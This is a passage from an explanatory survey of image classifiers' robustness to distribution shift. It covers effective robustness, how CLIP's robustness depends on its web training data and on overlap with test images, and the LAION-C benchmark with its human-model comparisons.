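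Clean accuracy predicted accuracy very well under most of the natural shifts. The fitted line's *r*², the share of the variation between networks that it accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and 0.83 to 0.95 on individual frames from two video collections. ImageNet-A was an exception because the way its images were filtered makes the relationship nonlinear. On ImageNetV2, then, a standard network's design affected its accuracy almost entirely through its effect on clean accuracy.

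Most of the robustness methods stayed close to the line too. Among networks at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several ResNeXts trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5 points. These gains are small for so much data, and extra data didn't always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

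Taori and colleagues then tested whether the quantity of data could explain the gains by training networks on subsets of ImageNet, from half to one thirty-second of its size. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy on both the old and new photographs, but the networks stayed on the same line. Cutting the number of classes had the same result. More data of the same kind therefore made the networks more accurate without making them more robust in this sense. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter. However, they could only test sets smaller than ImageNet, and extra data might improve robustness only above that size.

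The comparison also measured whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. Among nonstandard networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy under corruptions and −0.05 with average accuracy under adversarial perturbations. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others. Although such corruptions can help identify robust networks, training on images with altered brightness or blur did not substantially improve effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

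### ImageNet-R and the case for synthetic training

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues were more optimistic about synthetic methods in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out. ImageNet-R is a natural shift, but it changes textures far more than ImageNetV2 does.

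They also introduced a data augmentation method called DeepAugment. It passes each training picture through a network that normally compresses images or increases their resolution, while randomly distorting the network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The resulting picture still shows the same object but has unusual colours and textures. The results in the table below are for a ResNet-50 unless otherwise noted.

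| Change | Accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 |
| Pre-training on 14 million labelled pictures | 93.0 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| Self-attention layers | 93.0 | 36.8 | 56.2 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | 43.5 |
| Speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | 54.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 91.1 | 41.5 | 49.6 |
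| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 45.2 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 93.2 | 41.3 | 51.9 |

Using DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points while clean accuracy barely changed, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. Of the methods compared, adversarial training had the smallest drop from clean accuracy to ImageNet-R accuracy, but it also had the lowest ImageNet-R accuracy. Ranking the methods by the drop alone would therefore have put the one that did worst on ImageNet-R first.

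Hendrycks and colleagues built other test sets to vary conditions more selectively. In StreetView StoreFronts, a network identifies the type of business in a photograph, and the year, camera or country is changed one at a time. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shops had an error rate of 27.2% on similar photographs, between 27.7% and 28.6% when the year or camera changed, and 56.7% on French shops. The best augmentation, AugMix, lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%, so distorting textures did little to prepare the network for different shopfronts. DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, viewpoint and visibility of clothes, and Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 naturally blurred photographs.

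They used these sets and ImageNet-C to test four hypotheses, each that a particular type of change improves robustness. Their verdicts, which they call highly simplified, are below.

| Proposed remedy | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Helped | Helped | Helped | No clear help |
| Self-attention | Helped | Helped | No clear help | No clear help |
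| Diverse data augmentation | Helped | Helped | Helped | No clear help |
| Pre-training on more data | Helped | Helped | No clear help | No clear help |

Whether pre-training appears to improve robustness depends on which pre-training data one counts. A ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on Instagram images scored 75.8% on ImageNet-R, while one without that pre-training scored 42.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues set this result aside because Instagram has many drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that network.

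### How far the two studies disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as a refutation of Taori and colleagues. The results do refute the strong claim that synthetic augmentation can't help with natural shifts. But in their published version, Taori and colleagues claim only that there is "often little to no transfer", and they accept the result on ImageNet-R, where they calculate that combining DeepAugment and AugMix gives an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

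Their measurements also show what happens to the same combination on ImageNetV2. All three networks below are ResNeXt-101s of the same size.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.3 | 49.7 | −0.34 |
| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 65.6 | 0.25 |
| A billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 82.7 | 60.8 | 1.59 |

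Augmentation added 16 points under corruptions and about half a point on ImageNetV2's re-collected photographs. Instagram training added less under corruptions and more on ImageNetV2. The two papers' experiments are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about how much to conclude from them. The results would make sense together if augmentation helps mainly when its altered images resemble the shifted test images. DeepAugment's strange textures, for example, resemble paintings and embroidery more than new Flickr photographs.

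Every method that helped with artificial blur also helped with the real blur in Real Blurry Images, which directly supports using ImageNet-C as a stand-in for real corruptions. The dataset is small and covers only blur, so this evidence is limited to transfer from a simulated corruption to its real version.

A model can also be robust to natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs, but not to artificial ones such as noise, blur and stylisation. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) defines a model as robust if it has at least 75% clean accuracy and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under a shift. A large version of CLIP kept 94% of its clean accuracy under natural shifts but only 68% under artificial ones. Two other models trained on pictures and captions also met this definition under natural shifts, but they had no results for artificial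 shifts.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested whether the close relation between clean and shifted accuracy holds beyond ImageNet. They used more than 3,000 models and several kinds of data, including satellite images and photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures. CIFAR-10 in the table is a set of very small pictures in ten classes.

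| Training data | Shifted test data | *R*² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet photographs | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
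| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pre-training on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras alone | New cameras | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it. Old and new methods followed the same line. Clean accuracy is therefore a convenient guide for choosing a model, as long as the line holds for the shift in question.

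Pre-training on ImageNet changed the relation for only some datasets. Pre-trained networks that were then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the original line, while those trained on the wildlife photographs followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a network classify photographs from new wildlife cameras but help little with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

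They also applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without further training. These networks lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from learning patterns specific to the original dataset. The rest seems to come from the new images being harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets.

The relation did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images for detecting tumour tissue. The training images come from some hospitals and the shifted images from another, where staining and imaging differ. Models with about 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance for two classes) and 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. No single baseline makes sense for such data, and effective robustness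 calculated from one could be off by tens of percentage points.

### A simple model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model that explains how a line can arise. It has two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1, and each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. The inputs of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers with the sign of the total. If θ is its list of weights, its accuracy is

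$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The inverse, Φ⁻¹(acc), is the probit of the accuracy. It plays almost the same role as the logit, and here it has a direct meaning, since it measures how many standard deviations separate the centre of a class from the classifier's boundary.

Now let a shift multiply the centre by α and the spread by γ, and also move the centre a distance *r* in a random direction Δ. The same calculation gives

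$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}')=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})+\frac{r}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The last term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. This leaves a straight line with slope α/γ that is the same for every linear classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for instance, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy scores about 72% under the shift, and one with 90% scores about 82%.

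The derivation also suggests how the relation could fail. Someone who knows the classifier can choose Δ to reduce its accuracy, as in an adversarial attack. Pre-training data may contain information about Δ, which would let a network score above the line. The shift may also change the shape of the scatter by adding more spread in some directions than in others, relative to the original data.

Miller and colleagues tested the last possibility using Gaussian noise, for which the linear fit was poor. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, but ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 pictures, *R*² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good support for one prediction of a very simple model, but it doesn't explain why the linear fit is so good for fog, which also changes how pixels vary.

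### When better clean accuracy means worse accuracy under a shift

These results don't rule out cases where higher clean accuracy comes with lower accuracy under shift. Suppose a classifier separates two kinds of animal, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs but only 5% of the shifted ones. A classifier that uses only the animal scores 85% on both. Another that uses the background on a random tenth of the pictures, and the animal on the rest, scores 86% on clean pictures and 77% on shifted ones. Choosing between them by clean accuracy would select the one that does worse under the shift.

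Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trade-offs in practice. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting values and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. They then trained thousands more last layers with a method that pushes them to use different features, which produced a wider range of accuracies and made the trade-off much easier to see. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the original hospitals up to a point, then fell.

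Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse relation because of the models they chose. When they kept only their ordinary models trained for ten passes, and plotted those from all ten starting networks on one graph, the relation disappeared. The graph showed only a vertical stripe of models with similar clean accuracy and very different accuracy under the shift. A study that keeps only the models with the best clean accuracy, as many do, can miss the relation in the same way.

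Retraining only the last layer is an unusual way to obtain a range of models, and the ordinary models differed little in clean accuracy. But Teney and colleagues also trained standard networks on five other datasets, and on four of them found inverse relations, to varying extents, between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. They also give a mathematical reason. In a linear model, adding a feature whose link with the answer weakens enough under the shift always lowers the error on the original data and raises it on the shifted data. They expect inverse relations to be more common under large shifts, and advise testers not to assume a positive relation without checking.

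*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) later extended the question to how well image classifiers detect pictures that belong to none of their classes, the ability that ImageNet-O tests. Among networks less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, detection improved with clean accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks the correlation was −0.08, so detection did not improve with accuracy and perhaps declined slightly. Most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained, which may partly explain the positive correlation.

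*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares 3,000 transformer designs on eight shifted datasets using rank correlations, which don't require a straight-line relation. For tables that include text, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that training on uncurated text can make predictions from a straight-line fit spurious. It also reports a score that weights every class equally alongside accuracy, because overall accuracy can hide failures on rare classes.

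*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses a similar correction to study language models on several shifted test sets. It removes the part of each score predicted by performance on the original data, then correlates the remainders between pairs of shifted sets. Without this correction, two shifted sets could appear to measure the same kind of robustness just because better models score higher on both.

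### Choosing the baseline for models with different training data

Effective robustness depends on clean accuracy, which is hard to define when models are trained on different data. ImageNet's test photographs are in distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but already somewhat out of distribution for one trained on captioned pictures from the web.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of clean test set can reverse a comparison of robustness. They tested 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP-type models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures. When they measured clean accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models looked more robust, because they generally had higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models with the same clean accuracy.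 When they measured clean accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In both cases, the models that looked more robust were those whose training data was less like the clean test set. Their low clean scores lowered the accuracy expected of them on ImageNetV2, which made their actual results look better.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict accuracy under the shift from both clean tests. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two, the baseline becomes

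$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line. To fit the plane, they also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. When they repeated the experiment with 15 million captioned pictures from LAION, another web collection, most of the apparent advantage of the caption-trained models disappeared.

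| Training data of CLIP-type models | Shifted test set | Effective robustness, ImageNet baseline (points) | Effective robustness, two-test baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Average of four sets | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| LAION | Average of four sets | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |

The two-test baseline also fits much better, raising *R*² from 0.216 to 0.982 in the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R. Because a good fit is weaker evidence when it is measured on the same models used to fit the plane, Shi and colleagues also tested downloaded models that were not used to fit it. For LAION-trained models from OpenCLIP, switching to the two-test baseline reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

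These results suggest that one could have predicted the caption-trained models' accuracy on sketches and renditions from their accuracy on ordinary pictures of both kinds, and that training with captions adds little beyond this. The models are still just as accurate on sketches and renditions, so someone choosing a model should still look at its accuracy on the relevant pictures.

The method has practical limits. The labels for the YFCC and LAION tests came from automatically matching captions with class names, so some are probably wrong. Shi and colleagues assume that the two clean tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted set, and they suggest using the method only where the baseline fits well. The main limit is that the tester can build a matching clean test only by knowing what each model trained on. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its training data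 private.

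## Checking that the test is new to the model

A high score on a robustness test is evidence of correct extrapolation only if the changed images are new to the model. That was a fair assumption for sketches and paintings when networks trained on ImageNet alone. But a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images could get the same score either by applying what it learned from photographs to sketches or because it trained on many sketches. We can't tell which from the score, and we need to know to predict how the model will handle the next unfamiliar kind of picture.

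### CLIP and the source of its robustness

The question became pressing with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned web pictures so that a picture's numbers would be close to those of its own caption and far from those of others. To classify a picture, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption has the numbers closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the test's labels.

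CLIP had much higher effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts) than earlier models. Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on the re-collected photographs of ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under a range of natural shifts by up to 75%. Most of that advantage disappeared when they adapted the model to ImageNet using its labels.

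CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the contrastive objective (pulling matching image-caption pairs together and pushing others apart). They ruled out the number of images by citing earlier experiments with smaller training sets by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues.

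To test the effect of training captions, one study recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. It then trained one model on the photographs with these captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both models showed roughly the same relationship between clean and shifted accuracy, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting training from the text network of OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

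The reverse experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned pictures on which CLIP training does give higher effective robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the pictures alone, using SimCLR. They then trained it further on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, with that class as the label. This model never processed a sentence, but its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a model trained with CLIP on the whole set. Its effective robustness was also similar.

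The remaining two causes had little effect. Changing the test captions in over a hundred ways sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering clean accuracy, much as mixing in random answers does. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive objectives showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the kind of images the models were trained on. The strongest evidence for it comes from comparing models trained on the same pictures, which avoids the problem Shi and colleagues later found in comparing models with different training data. But the result doesn't show why web images help. Their variety might teach a model features that work on unfamiliar pictures, or they might already include pictures like those in the tests.

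One result from the original CLIP experiments points towards the second explanation. CLIP had only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that very simple classifiers can recognize, and Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

### Removing images that resemble the test

The most obvious form of overlap is a test image that also appears in the training data. Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for this and found a median overlap of 2.2%. At that median, memorization could inflate CLIP's score by at most 2.2 points, even if CLIP would otherwise have missed every overlapping image.

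In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked at training images that merely resemble test images, as well as near-copies. They used LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web pictures on which other researchers had reproduced CLIP. One of their tests was ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

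They measured the similarity *s* of two pictures as the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produces for them, so *s* is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches whose closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38 to 69% on sketches with a duplicate in the training data. This alone doesn't prove that similar training pictures caused the correct answers, since a strange drawing is both less likely to have a close match and harder to recognise.

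They therefore removed similar pictures and trained CLIP again. To make training affordable, they first cut LAION-400M to about 200 million pictures by dropping duplicates and very similar images, which barely affected accuracy, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They then removed any web picture *x* for which some test image *t* satisfied

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

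For instance, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketched dog has a similarity of 0.6, every web picture with a higher similarity to that sketch must be removed. The remaining web data are then no closer to the test than ImageNet is.

| Web pictures removed | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
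| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ImageNet-trained network with the same clean accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained on all the web pictures beats that by 36 points, and removing the closest pictures reduces its lead by only about five points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity to the test can't explain most of CLIP's performance. They also noted that the method is limited because it removes sketches of dogs that closely resemble a test sketch of a dog but leaves many sketches of other things.

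### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed sketches and similar pictures altogether in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They divided the same 200 million web pictures into photographs, renditions (sketches, paintings, clip art and the like) and ambiguous cases such as collages. They labelled 19,000 random web pictures and 12,000 pictures from the usual test sets by hand, mainly according to whether each picture kept fine surface texture, as photographs do, or simplified it. They then trained classifiers on some of these labels, applied them to the whole collection, and kept only pictures classified with very high confidence.

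This gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The other 64% of the collection could not be classified with enough certainty to use. The classifiers also found photographs in several test sets that were supposed to contain only renditions, including ImageNet-R, so the researchers made cleaned versions of those test sets.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million pictures. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests. Five of these tests contain photographs, and the other seven contain renditions.

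| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained on photographs did slightly better than the random-sample model on photographs, but less than half as well on renditions. Putting 13 million renditions into the photograph set, without any ambiguous pictures, restored the accuracy, so the set's lack of ambiguous pictures probably doesn't explain the poor result. The relative loss of accuracy stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that collecting more photographs wouldn't close the gap.

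About 5% of the held-out web pictures that the classifier accepted as photographs had a different label. Any renditions it wrongly accepted would have helped the photograph model, so the model's true accuracy on an unseen style may be a little below 17.8%.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the 2024 result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one, although several of them worked on both. They applied their strict classifiers to the training data of the earlier experiment and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% of the web pictures before any removal. The 2023 procedure had therefore removed the closest matches but left most of the renditions in the training data.

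The 2023 measurements show that CLIP doesn't need close matches to the test images, which is compatible with the 2024 finding that it needs many pictures in the same general style. Both results would make sense if a model can learn what dogs look like from photographs and how sketches work from drawings of cats, then combine the two to recognise a sketched dog. The 2023 paper raises this possibility but leaves it open. A direct test would remove every sketch of certain classes from the training data, keep all the other sketches, and check whether the model still recognised sketches of the removed classes.

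Combining familiar parts in a new way would still be extrapolation, though of a more limited kind than recognising drawings after training only on photographs. There was also some evidence of the harder kind. The photograph model's 17.8% is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Most of CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on having seen sketches, but it would be wrong to call it memorisation.

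The 2024 finding applies to renditions, but on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the photograph model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web data. Web photographs may already show chairs lying on their sides and teapots in bathrooms, as ObjectNet does, but nobody has an easy way to separate those pictures from the rest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that the images in ImageNet-A don't form a clear category that a classifier could find and remove.

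### Six distortions that should be rare on the web

Another approach is to leave the training data unchanged and make test images that are unlikely to be in it. Li and colleagues did this in 2025 with LAION-C, a successor to ImageNet-C with six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five strengths.

| Distortion | What it does | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar average colour | 4 × 4 tiles | 28 × 28 tiles |
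| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture in short, slanted line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid | Change of 50 | Change of 150 to 255 |

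The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set and show 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair. Li and colleagues removed by hand any picture that fitted two categories. There are 273 photographs per category and 131,040 distorted images in all. The team set the strongest level of distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

The best of the 58 models tested, a very large transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% accuracy over all distortions and strengths. A ResNet-50 with modern training scored 19.9%, and chance is 6.25%. The new test only partly changed the ranking of models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about five out of six pairs of models had the same order on both.

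### How strong the evidence of novelty is

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is not new to these models, but it doesn't establish that LAION-C is new to them. Glitch effects and photo mosaics are known styles of digital art, and the team based its glitch distortion on code that was already public, so the web probably contains at least a few pictures similar to LAION-C's.

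They also treat difficulty as evidence of novelty, because scores were lower and more spread out on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. But an image can be hard without being new. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object, which would make it hard to recognise however many such pictures a model had trained on. A new distortion can also be easy. One CLIP-trained transformer had 98.6% accuracy on the Luminance Checkerboard, which is no less artificial than the other five distortions. Judging novelty by difficulty also assumes that models extrapolate poorly, which is what the test is meant to find out. A model that extrapolated well would score highly on new images, and they would be mistaken for familiar ones.

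The third kind of evidence is a distance between image collections called FID (Fréchet inception distance). A network turns every image into a list of features. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average features of the two collections, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are their covariance matrices (which record how the features vary together), then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

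Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two collections with the same averages and covariances have a distance of zero. Li and colleagues used features from a CLIP-trained transformer and found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

FID doesn't depend on whether models classify the images correctly, so it avoids the circularity of the argument from difficulty. But it compares whole collections, and a few hundred thousand mosaics would hardly change the average of a collection with hundreds of millions of pictures. Some of each distance also comes from the choice of photographs, so the distance from LAION to the same photographs without distortion would be a useful baseline. The evidence supports the claim that LAION-C is less like LAION than ImageNet-C is. It is also plausible that models have never been trained on these distortions,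 but nobody has verified it.

The training method, as well as the training images, can affect how new a test is to the model. EVA learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this might explain its success when shapes or stickers hide the object. If so, those distortions were less new to EVA than you would conclude from searching its training images. The evidence is mixed, though, because BEiT-v2 also trained on pictures with hidden parts, and it did fairly well on Stickers (43.8%) but poorly on Geometric Shapes (11.8%).

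### Checking that the task is still possible

Low scores might only mean that the distortions destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer, already trained on web pictures and then ImageNet, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
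|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

This shows that many of the images can still be classified. On the strongest Vertical Lines images, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so nearly all of them still contained enough information to identify the category. Accuracy on the strongest Mosaic images reached only 47.7%, and some of those may be impossible to classify.

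The large gains also suggest that the model hadn't already learned to handle most of these distortions. But they don't show that the remaining information comes from the object, and Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably relied on spurious features that people would not use, such as visible bits of background.

The same experiment shows that LAION-C could quickly stop being a test of extrapolation. The images and code are public, and a developer who trained on them would gain about 30 points on average. The team asks others not to train on the set except for analysis, but outsiders can't check whether developers comply when a model's training data is private.

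### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They had practised on other distortions, so the test distortions were fairly new to them too. The models in this table were not fine-tuned on LAION-C.

| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
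|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and beat them easily on the other three. In Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiments, by contrast, people clearly outperformed networks under several distortions. A gap of three or four points could easily be chance. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each, so "best person" means the best of about six people.

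Two general-purpose models from 2024 did about as well overall as the best people, who averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Such scores depend on how the tester asks the question. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that testing methods can inflate or depress the scores of models that take both pictures and text, for example by discarding answers that aren't on the list of classes. A difference of a few points is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-4o sees better than Gemini, or worse than an ordinary classifier.

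Equal accuracy doesn't mean that a model and a person recognise objects in the same way. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same images. Let $p_o$ be the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their mistakes are unrelated, chance alone would produce an agreement of

$$p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

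$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the two fail on exactly the same images. Suppose a model is right on 80% of images and a person on 60%. By chance, both would be right on 48% of images and both wrong on 8%, so they would agree on 56%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.32.

On LAION-C, the highest values between models and people were only a little above 0.4, similar to those earlier work found for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. They suspect that models use the background when stickers or shapes hide the object.

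Two limitations weaken this comparison somewhat. First, κ can't reach 1 when the model and the person differ in accuracy. In the example above, they can agree on at most 80% of images, which limits κ to about 0.55, so a model far more accurate than people will have a low κ for that reason alone. Second, only one person saw each image, so we don't know how well two people would agree on the same images. This makes it hard to say how far a κ of 0.4 is from humanlike.

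If they are right, some of the high scores come from shortcuts. A model that identifies a boat from a strip of visible water could fail on a boat in a car park, with or without stickers.

### A procedure for checking novelty

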